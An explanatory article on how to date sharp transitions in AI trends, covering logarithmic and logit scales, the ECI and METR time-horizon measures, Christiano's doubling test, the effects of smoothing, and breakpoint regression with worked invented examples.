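# Dating a sharp transition in AI capability, adoption and economic trends

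## What does it mean to date a sharp transition in AI?

Researchers track artificial intelligence (AI) by repeatedly measuring the scores of the best models on standard tests, the computing power developers use for training, the share of firms that use AI, the revenue of the companies that sell it, and the output of whole economies. Measurements of one of these quantities, in date order, form a trend series. Dating a sharp transition means establishing that a series has departed from its earlier trend, that the change has lasted, and roughly when it began. A lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series is a trend break, and its estimated date is the breakpoint.

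A typical claim of a sharp transition was made in November 2026, after METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on the choice of series and date and on a comparison of two growth rates, and a reader can accept one of these while rejecting another.

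### Steady growth on a logarithmic scale

Many AI series grow by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. A quantity that doubles every year might go from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and 160. Its yearly gain keeps getting larger even though its growth rate stays the same, so on an ordinary chart the latest stretch always looks like a sudden acceleration. A logarithmic scale removes this illusion by giving equal ratios equal heights, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 80 to 160. If a series starts at x₀ and grows at rate g, its value after t years is x₀(1 + g)ᵗ. The logarithm of that value is log x₀ + t·log(1 + g), which plots as a straight line with slope log(1 + g). The series doubles every log 2 / log(1 + g) years, or about every 23 years at 3% annual growth.

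On a logarithmic chart, a trend break appears as a jump or a bend in a line. Analysts often express a bend as a slope ratio, which is the logarithmic growth rate after a chosen breakpoint divided by the rate before it. A series that doubled every year before the breakpoint and quadrupled every year after it has a slope ratio of 2.

### Four shapes

The invented series below all start at 10.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
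|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Level shift | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Slope change | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| Smooth acceleration | 10 | 15 | 30 | 75 | 225 | 788 | 3,150 |

In a level shift, the series jumps once and then returns to its old growth rate. Here it quadruples between years 2 and 3 and afterwards doubles each year as before, so it stays one year ahead of where it would have been. In a slope change, the faster rate persists. The two rows are identical through year 3, so an analyst in that year cannot tell them apart. By year 6 they differ by a factor of eight.

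Smooth acceleration has no breakpoint. In the last row, the yearly growth factor rises from 1.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and no single year stands out. Splitting this series still produces a high slope ratio, about 2.1 for a split at year 2, 1.9 at year 3 and 1.7 at year 4. A high slope ratio therefore does not prove that anything happened on the chosen date, and the statistical methods for estimating breaks have to test for that separately.

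These distinctions matter in real disputes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step at the model Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's report rule out that reading, leaving a slope change as the explanation. A theoretical argument supports smooth acceleration. A system that could do any task a human can do, however long, would have no upper limit on task length, so any measure based on task length must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR (2026) calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how such growth would unfold.

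### The measures

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of it, so no single one can cover many years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using cases where several models took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations among its uses.

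The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that only differences between models and relative changes in slope are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain represents the same advance anywhere on the scale, so steady progress plots as a straight line without taking a logarithm. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and uses a different scale, so AECI points can't be compared directly with ECI points.

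METR's time horizon measures an AI model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% (or 80%, for a stricter version). In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure describes how difficult the work is in human hours, not how long GPT-5 can run unsupervised, and AI models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every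 seven months since 2019 and might have sped up since 2024.

Individual time-horizon estimates are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR trusts the slope over several years far more than any single estimate. The uncertainty grows as models begin to solve the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR also state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

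Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it measures an input to AI rather than a result. Analysts nearly always plot it on a logarithmic scale because it ranges over many powers of ten. Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that took in $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion. It reflects changes sooner than annual revenue does, but it can also multiply one good month by twelve. Adoption surveys measure the share of firms or individuals who say they use AI. That share cannot pass 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually whatever happens to the technology, and rewording the question can produce a level shift even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

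The usual measures for the economy as a whole are output and two kinds of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. If output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and the capital stock by 4%, labour productivity grows by about 2%. If labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%, total factor productivity grows by 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 0.8%. The difference matters for AI because a firm that buys more machines per worker raises labour productivity even if the machines are no better than last year's.

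### Three events that share the name "take-off"

The word "take-off" refers to a lasting change to something much faster, and writers apply it to three different things.

One meaning of a sharp transition is faster AI progress, where measured capability starts rising faster and keeps rising at the faster rate. This applies whatever the cause, such as more spending on compute or a better training method.

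A sharp transition can also mean that AI starts speeding up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a programming assistant that does, say, 1% of the work of building the next AI model. A later assistant might do 5% or 50%, and a system that could do everything humans do would by definition do all of it, at greater speed and in millions of copies. A capability series can't establish this by itself, because it doesn't show what caused the progress. METR looked for evidence of the causes at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that training compute had not begun to scale faster, and that it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, though human researchers still directed the work. AI could also speed up its own development without a visible bend in the trend, if its help only made up for ideas becoming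 harder to find.

The last meaning is faster economic growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of such growth, building on the economist William Nordhaus's tests for an "economic singularity". On 1 July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. Two people can therefore agree on all the data but disagree about whether take-off has begun, if one means capability at a leading company and the other means world output.

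### Christiano's doubling test

The economic meaning has the most exact definition, although earlier usage was loose. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. But AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) notes that the criteria for whether a take-off had occurred at all generally remained ambiguous. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone with output statistics can apply. An economic take-off is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

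A doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, and a doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose a world economy starts at 100 and grows by 3%, 8%, 15%, 25%, 40%, 65% and 110% in successive years. Output more than doubles in four years, from 103 at the end of year 1 to 224 at the end of year 5, and the first one-year doubling comes in year 7. Both doublings can be dated, and the take-off is slow because the four-year doubling finishes first. In a second economy, growth stays at 3% for five years and then jumps to 150%. Output rose by less than 13% in the four years before the jump, so the take-off is fast.

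A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense need not feel slow. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI output triples every year and simply adds to human output. If human output stays at 100, AI output goes through roughly 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300, and the total through 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. The first one-year doubling is the step from 200 to 400. The economy almost doubled over the four years before it, and ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though little seemed to be happening in the first two of those four years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the economy would fall short of the four-year doubling, so the classification depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than roughly threefold a year.

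AI Impacts also applied the test to estimates of past world output, checking whether output had ever doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for those millennia are sparse, but a fast economic take-off would have no precedent in the last five thousand years of this data.

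The test classifies a take-off by which of two events comes first, so it can't be applied until one of them has happened. A take-off counts as slow if output completes a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling, and as fast if a one-year doubling comes first. Some writers on AI risk also object to using output as the measure, since AI systems might become powerful enough to determine the future before the growth statistics change.

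### What depends on the date

A breakpoint narrows the list of possible causes, because a cause has to precede its effect. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without this feature. If capability began to rise faster then, reasoning models are the obvious candidate. A second acceleration in October 2025 would need another explanation, because reasoning models were already a year old. The inference is weaker when the analyst chose the date based on the suspected cause, as in Epoch AI's comparison, which starts from the release of reasoning models.

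The date also determines which stretch of data a forecaster extrapolates. Going from the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 to one month of working time, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes just over five doublings. That is three years if each doubling takes seven months, or about twenty months if each takes four. Smooth acceleration widens the range much further. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing only the assumption about how far growth departs from a plain exponential can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050. All such extrapolations assume that the series tracks something that matters outside the test. Naam disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

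Some commitments take effect only once AI progress has accelerated. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Doubling is measured against a baseline, so dating the transition later can add months of fast progress to the baseline and lower the ratio. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

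## Which indicators can show a break, and how do scale and smoothing move its date?

Economists who study recessions sort indicators by timing. Leading indicators turn before the economy as a whole, coincident indicators turn with it, and lagging indicators turn after it. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* from the Conference Board, the business research group that compiles the main American indexes, lists new orders, housing permits and share prices as leading, employment and production as coincident, and the average length of unemployment as lagging. Economists use the coincident series to define the cycle and measure the timing of the other series against them.

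AI has no agreed counterpart to the business cycle, so whether an indicator leads, coincides or lags depends on which take-off the analyst wants to date. Benchmark scores coincide with a take-off in capability, and revenue lags it. If the take-off is in economic growth, benchmark scores lead, adoption and revenue roughly coincide with it, and output statistics lag. The table shows timing relative to a take-off in economic growth.

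| | Leading: compute, capability scores | Coincident: adoption, revenue, electricity use | Lagging: output, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days to months after a model's release | Weeks to months | Months for the figures, possibly years for the effect |
| Revision | Old scores shift as new results arrive | Surveys change their questions | Agencies revise figures long after publication |
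| Ease of gaming | High for public benchmarks | Moderate for revenue, low for electricity | Low |
| Ceiling | Benchmarks fill up within a few years | Adoption stops at 100% | None |
| Length of history | A few years for most scores, longer for compute | A few years, except for electricity | Decades |

A leading indicator is useful only if analysts know how early it turns and how often it gives false alarms. The Conference Board could check this against repeated recessions. Its leading index turned down 8 to 20 months before the economy did, and the rule of thumb that three monthly declines in a row signal a recession gave false alarms in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Analysts can't check AI indicators this way because there is no series of past AI take-offs.

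Capability scores arrive quickly but have the most measurement problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may report only flattering results. To offset this, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. An old model's ECI score can also shift slightly when new data come in.

Epoch AI estimates that a single benchmark lasts only one to three years before the best models all score near the top. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR's time horizon instead becomes less precise near its limit, because its hardest tasks take people only about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could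 have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Adoption surveys are harder to manipulate, but Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that they typically record whether a firm uses AI and not how much. A firm that goes from one chatbot subscription to running half its operations on AI doesn't change the adoption rate. Joining different surveys can also mislead. Of two British surveys they compare, one found 20% of firms using or testing AI in 2023 and the other found 19% in 2024, so an analyst who joined them would conclude that adoption had fallen. The US Census Bureau's change to its question on AI creates the same problem within a single survey.

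Revenue doesn't capture use by people who don't pay. Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service in May 2025, compared with roughly 400 million weekly users. They suggest electricity output as a useful sign of AI use because countries already measure it well. But more efficient chips could slow the growth of electricity demand even while AI use was speeding up.

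Output and productivity have the longest records and come closest to what an economic take-off means. Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose direct measures of economic impact for its tracker for that reason, in preference to "more leading, speculative indicators". But these measures register change late. Writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Diane Coyle called GDP growth at best a lagging indicator. Statistical categories take years to reflect a changed economy. Coyle and Poquiz observe that if input-output tables had existed when steam power arrived, they would have shown more engines and more cotton without revealing the factory system. Measured output may even fall at first if AI replaces a paid medical or legal service with a cheaper one that works equally well.

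### The false elbow

Suppose a series doubles every year, and an analyst plots it on a linear axis that just fits the highest value. The curve stays below a twentieth of the chart's height until about 4.3 years before the right-hand edge, because log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3. Readers see an elbow somewhere around there. The elbow falls in about September 2016 if the data stop at the end of 2020, but in about September 2022 if they run to the end of 2026, even though the growth rate is the same throughout.

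This illusion was central to a dispute over *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that growth becomes explosive beyond the "knee" of the curve. A blog post titled *singularity is near* (2005) replied that exponential curves have no knees, and that the apparent knee always seems recent because it always sits near the right edge. Kevin Kelly similarly wrote at The Technium that the moment of apparent take-off will always be "just about now". Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, plotted one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

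Kurzweil (2006) conceded the mathematics in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* but argued that levels still matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, again in three doublings, and the consequences were far greater.

For some purposes, the date when a series passes an important level matters more than a change of pace. But passing a level isn't a trend break, and someone has to choose the level. Modis put the start of the population explosion at about 1950, when there were 2.5 billion people, but noted that some historians put it three centuries earlier on the same curve, in the middle of the 17th century, when there were about 700 million.

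The false elbow disappears on a logarithmic axis, and a real slope change stays at the same date however much of the series the analyst plots. Totals that combine several series are an exception. For example, a company might have steady revenue of 100 from older products, plus AI revenue that starts at 1 and doubles each year. Its total revenue grows by 1% in the first year and 39% in the seventh, so even a logarithmic chart bends upwards. Plotting the two revenue streams separately would show that neither has changed its growth rate.

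### Shares near 0% and 100%

A logarithmic axis doesn't suit a share, which has a ceiling as well as a floor. The usual remedy is the logit transform, which replaces a share p with the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a share is the natural log of its odds. It is 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about 4.6 at 99%. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the odds grow at a constant percentage rate, so the logit follows a straight line. In the invented example below, the odds of a firm using AI double every year.

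| Year | Share of firms | Gain over two years, in points | Multiple of the share two years earlier | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | | | −4.60 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 | −3.21 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 10.0 | 3.6 | −1.82 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 25.4 | 2.8 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 72.1% | 32.8 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 19.1 | 1.3 | 2.34 |

Measured in percentage points, adoption speeds up until about year 7 and then slows down. Its percentage growth rate falls from the beginning. On the logit scale, adoption rises by a constant 1.39 every two years.

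Benchmark scores need a further correction if guessing earns points or faulty questions cap the score. For one of its indices, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) first rescales each score as (raw − guessing) / (maximum − guessing). On MMLU, guessing earns 25% and the practical maximum is about 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, a gain of 0.37 on the logit scale before rescaling and 0.92 after.

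The transform magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. Moving from 98% to 99% adds about as much to the transformed score as moving from 50% to 67%, so on a test of 100 questions, one lucky answer near the top can look like a substantial advance. The transform is undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Does capability have a unit?

The logit is also built into the main capability indices. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and steepness a, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), and the logit of that score is a(C − D). One ECI point therefore corresponds to a fixed change in the logit on any given benchmark. The logistic curve is a convention, and another S-shaped curve might fit the same scores about as well and would space the models differently.

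METR's method has nearly the same form, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of C, so a straight ECI line and a steep time-horizon curve can describe the same progress. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. Suppose a model at 130 points has a horizon of 20 minutes. Four gains of 5 points then bring the index to 150, while the horizon lengthens by 20, 40, 80 and 160 minutes. If each gain takes the same time, splitting the series in the middle gives a slope ratio of 1 in ECI points and 4 in minutes.

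Neither task length in hours nor the ECI is obviously the right scale for capability. If capability were proportional to task length in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at under five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about twelve, would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined, which few people would accept for two successive versions of one product. The time people need may rise exponentially as a task gets harder for them, in which case part of the steepness comes from measuring tasks in human time. But there is no better reason to think that equal steps on the ECI are equal steps in what an AI system can do for a scientist or a business.

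How much the choice of scale matters depends on the shape of the change. Replacing a score y with any smooth, increasing function f(y) multiplies its rate of change by f′(y). At a sharp bend, f′(y) is the same just before and just after, so it cancels out of the ratio of the two slopes, and the bend keeps both its date and that ratio. When acceleration is gradual, a change of scale can create it or remove it. In practice the data are too sparse to measure slopes on either side of a single day, so analysts compare stretches of a year or more, and over those the choice of scale affects the ratio.

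A measure's trend can also bend because of the tasks it contains, rather than a change in AI progress. METR's task set combines very short software actions with much longer jobs, and the benchmarks behind the ECI shifted towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared. Longer tasks can separate models more sharply. If a job needs 20 correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole job from 12% to 36%. An index that does not fully correct for this will appear to speed up when the best models move from the short tasks to the long ones. If this happened in two indices at the same time, both would show a break at the same date, but their agreement would not be independent evidence for it.

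A seam between easy and hard tests could explain a shared bend, but this needs testing case by case. In principle, the bend's timing across developers offers a check. The seam lies at a particular score, so a developer two years behind the leaders should reach the bend about two years later, whereas an industry-wide change of method should affect developers at more similar dates.

Epoch AI treats only differences between models and relative changes in slope as meaningful in its ECI scores, and it notes that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This is a reasonable case for comparisons within the scale, provided the tests behind it have stayed comparable. Others can then check a claim that benchmark progress, measured in ECI points, became twice as fast, but such a claim doesn't show that AI became useful twice as fast.

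### Which models enter the series

A record series keeps only models that beat every earlier one, so it follows the frontier and can never fall. A series of every named release from the main developers also includes disappointing models, but it depends on what companies choose to call a new version. A daily series records the best score available each day, so it has a value even when nothing new has come out.

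More frequent releases can make a daily series rise faster even when the underlying technology is not improving any faster. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. The developer releases it at the start of each year for two years, and then at the start of every month. The best public score averages 0 in the first year and 12 in the second. In the third it climbs from 24 to 35 and averages 29.5, and in the fourth it averages 41.5. The yearly gains are therefore 12, 17.5 and 12. The larger gain in the third year is a level shift, which occurs because the developer now releases improvements it used to hold back.

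More frequent releases also raise a record series slightly, even when no model is better. Every score contains some error, and a record is more likely when the error is favourable. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score among four equally capable models will be about 2 points too high on average, and the best among twelve will be more than 3 points too high. To guard against the effects of release frequency, Epoch AI repeats its analysis on four versions of each series, one of which connects successive records with straight lines.

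### What a moving average does to a break

Monthly figures are often so noisy that analysts average them before looking for a change. A trailing average takes the mean of the latest twelve months, while a centred average takes the mean of the six months before each date and the six months after it. In the table, a series has been growing by 10 units a year and stands at 100 when its growth jumps to 20 units a year. The data end 18 months after the break, and the growth figures are yearly rates.

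| Months from the break | Series | Trailing average | Growth of trailing average | Centred average | Growth of centred average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 95 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 10 | 101.25 | 15 |
| 6 | 110 | 101.25 | 15 | 110 | 20 |
| 12 | 120 | 110 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 18 | 130 | 120 | 20 | not available | not available |

The trailing 12-month average lags the level of the series by about six months. Its growth starts to rise at the break but takes twelve months to reach the new rate, so an abrupt change looks like a year of smooth acceleration. An analyst who dates the break by the halfway point, where growth is 15, will be six months late. Year-on-year change has the same delay, because the growth of a trailing 12-month average equals the series' current value minus its value a year earlier.

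The centred average puts the halfway point on the right date but spreads the bend over a year, so growth seems to pick up six months before anything happened. This can lead an analyst to rule out the real cause because it seems to come after the pickup. The average also ends six months before the latest data, leaving out the period that matters most for judging whether a take-off has just begun.

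### The Hodrick-Prescott filter and its end-point

Economists often use a more elaborate smoother that produces a value for every date, including the latest. The Hodrick-Prescott filter takes a series y and finds the trend g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ[(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first part penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. When λ is 0, the trend is the series itself. As λ becomes very large, the trend becomes a straight line. For quarterly data, most economists set λ to 1,600. Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott considered 5% a large quarterly movement around the trend and one-eighth of a percent a large change in the trend. The square of the ratio between these two figures is 1,600.

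The filter penalises any change of slope, so it rounds off a sudden one, and the smoothed trend starts to bend before the break. Trend estimates for the last few years of the series are also less reliable. In the middle of the series, the filter uses observations on both sides of each date, giving less weight to distant ones. At the end it has only earlier observations, so the latest trend value can change considerably as new data arrive, even if the agencies never revise an old figure.

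Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, showed how large the difference can be by applying the filter to American share prices. With the full data, the trend was almost flat through the 2000s and the 2008 crash appeared as a temporary dip. When he used only the data available at each date, the trend itself rose in expansions and fell in recessions. An observer in early 2009 could not have known that prices were about to recover, and would have taken much of the fall as permanent.

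Hamilton also criticises the filter for producing smooth, partly predictable cycles from a random walk, in which each change is unpredictable. He found such cycles in filtered share prices and consumer spending, whose unfiltered changes were hard to predict from their own past. He also estimated λ from a range of economic series and found values around 1 or lower, at which the filter would hardly smooth at all.

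Hamilton's replacement is a regression that predicts a series two years ahead from its four most recent quarterly values. The prediction is the trend, and the forecast error is the cycle. Moura, in a comment also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, responds that this method creates patterns of its own, still requires an arbitrary choice, and produces a trend that lags the data by construction. The lag is a serious drawback for dating a break. Today's trend value is a forecast from figures at least two years old, so a new growth rate hardly affects the trend until two years after it began. The forecast errors respond sooner, but they can't distinguish a lasting break from an ordinary boom. An analyst who wants a date does better to estimate the breakpoint directly from unsmoothed data.

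## How is the date of a break estimated, and how exact is it?

Segmented regression estimates a breakpoint by trying many possible dates, fitting one straight line to the data before each date and another to the data after it, and keeping the date whose lines fit best. Analysts use a scale on which steady growth is a straight line, such as the logarithm of a time horizon or the untransformed ECI.

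### Fitting the lines

The simplest model is a single line through the whole series. If y is the measured value, t the time and e the error that the line leaves unexplained, then

y = a + bt + e

A continuous two-slope model adds a term that stays at zero until the break date τ and then grows:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ) + e

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, and the two lines meet at τ. This model can represent a slope change but not a jump. To allow for a jump, the analyst fits two independent lines:

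y = a₁ + b₁t + e before τ

y = a₂ + b₂t + e from τ onwards

The jump at the break is then (a₂ − a₁) + (b₂ − b₁)τ.

For a given τ, the least-squares formula gives the values of the other parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors. No similar formula gives τ, so a computer tries candidate dates one by one. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates on its record series of ECI scores. It skipped the first and last tenth of the dates, where one of the lines would be fitted to only one or two points.

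The invented series below starts at 10, grows by 1 a year until year 4 and then grows by 3 a year. The readings in years 1, 4 and 6 are each off by one unit.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 26 |

A single line leaves squared errors that add up to 15.58. The continuous two-slope model does much better at most candidate dates.

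| Break at year | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 7.18 | 3.55 | 2.46 | 2.38 | 1.81 | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.39 | 9.15 |

Year 4.5 fits best, half a year after the true break, with slopes of about 1.1 and 3.1. The slopes are nearly right, but the date is much less certain because every candidate from 3.5 to 5.5 fits almost as well. Between years 4 and 5.5, the error falls, rises and falls again, so a program that started at year 5.5 and moved only to better neighbouring dates would stay there. This is why analysts search the whole range.

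The analyst also has to fit both lines at the same time. Epoch AI at first fitted them separately and then shifted the second to meet the first. After a reader pointed out that this could worsen the fit, Epoch AI estimated both lines at once, which moved the breakpoint by only one day.

### Choosing between one line and two

A model with more parameters can nearly always get closer to the data, so a smaller squared error doesn't by itself show that a series has a break. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a price for each parameter:

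BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of squared errors. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. A single line has two parameters. Including the break date, the continuous two-slope model has four and two independent lines have five.

In the invented series, the single line has a BIC of 9.3 and the two-slope model has −5.7, so the evidence for a bend is strong. The best pair of independent lines splits the data between years 4 and 5. Its squared error is 1.80, barely below the two-slope model's 1.81, and its extra parameter raises the BIC to −3.5. Half the difference between two BICs is roughly the logarithm of the odds between the models, so the difference of 2.2 favours the two-slope model, which has no jump, by about 3 to 1.

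Epoch AI's search used 17 record models. With that many points, a continuous bend has to reduce the squared error by at least 28% to beat a single line on the BIC, and two independent lines have to reduce it by at least 39%. These thresholds may still be too low, because the BIC treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, even though a date chosen from many candidates can fit noise more easily than a slope can.

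The comparison also depends on which models it includes. If a series accelerates smoothly along a parabola, with evenly spaced readings, two lines will beat one even though there is no break. The estimated break will fall in the middle of the period, and two more years of data will move it one year later. The estimated date of a real break should stay roughly the same as data are added, so a useful check is to re-estimate it on successively longer stretches of the series. Epoch AI acknowledged that in this analysis it had compared its two-slope model only with a straight line, not with smooth exponential growth.

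### Two dates from four ECI scores

The estimated date of a break can shift by months depending on whether the trend is fitted with a bend or a jump. Four AI models that each set a record on the ECI illustrate this.

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

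A line through the first two models rises by 4.2 points in 464 days, or about 3.3 points a year. A line through the last two rises by 24.7 points in 588 days, or about 15.3 points a year. These end-point slopes are for illustration and are not a fit, because they ignore every model released in between.

If the fit allows a jump between the two lines, the jump is about 5.8 points in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The first line would reach about 130.8 if extended to 12 September, and o1-mini scored 136.6.

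If the lines have to meet, the break is dated to the point where they cross. The second line gains about 12 points a year on the first, so the 5.8-point gap takes 5.8 / 12.0 ≈ 0.485 years, or 177 days, to open. The lines therefore cross 177 days before 12 September, on 19 March 2024. The same four scores date the break to September if a jump is allowed and to March if it isn't. The choice also affects the explanation, since a model released in September can't have caused a change in March.

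Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June, after the supposed break in March, yet its score lies about 3 points below the steeper line. A least-squares fit of the continuous model to these four points puts the break before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That leaves only GPT-4 on the earlier line, so every break date between the two releases gives the same squared error. These four points therefore can't date a bend, and they can place a jump only within the 84 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

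The disagreement persists even with more data. Epoch AI's continuous fit to its full record series bends in April 2024, whereas its separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024.

The scores in the table come from different editions of the index, including the one in which Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. Using all four scores from the 1 September 2026 edition (126.2, 130.0, 136.6 and 161.7) moves the crossing by only four days. The uncertainty within an edition matters much more. That edition gives o1-mini a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Using the lower figure moves the crossing to July 2024, and using the higher one moves it to January 2024.

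### Testing a date after searching for it

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data and then a separate line to each side of the date, and calculates

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / p] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2p)]

RSS₀ is the squared error of the single line, RSS₁ and RSS₂ are those of the two separate lines, and p is the number of parameters per line, here 2. A large F means splitting the data improved the fit more than noise usually would. For the invented series, a split between years 4 and 5 gives F = 19.1. With so few points, F would exceed 5.8 by chance only 5% of the time.

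This threshold of 5.8 is valid only if the analyst fixed the date beforehand, for example because a law took effect then. An analyst who tries every date and reports the largest F is more likely to find a high value by chance. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the false alarm rate rises less than this, but the increase is still serious. An analyst who looks at a chart and tests the date where it seems to bend is also searching, even though they run only one test.

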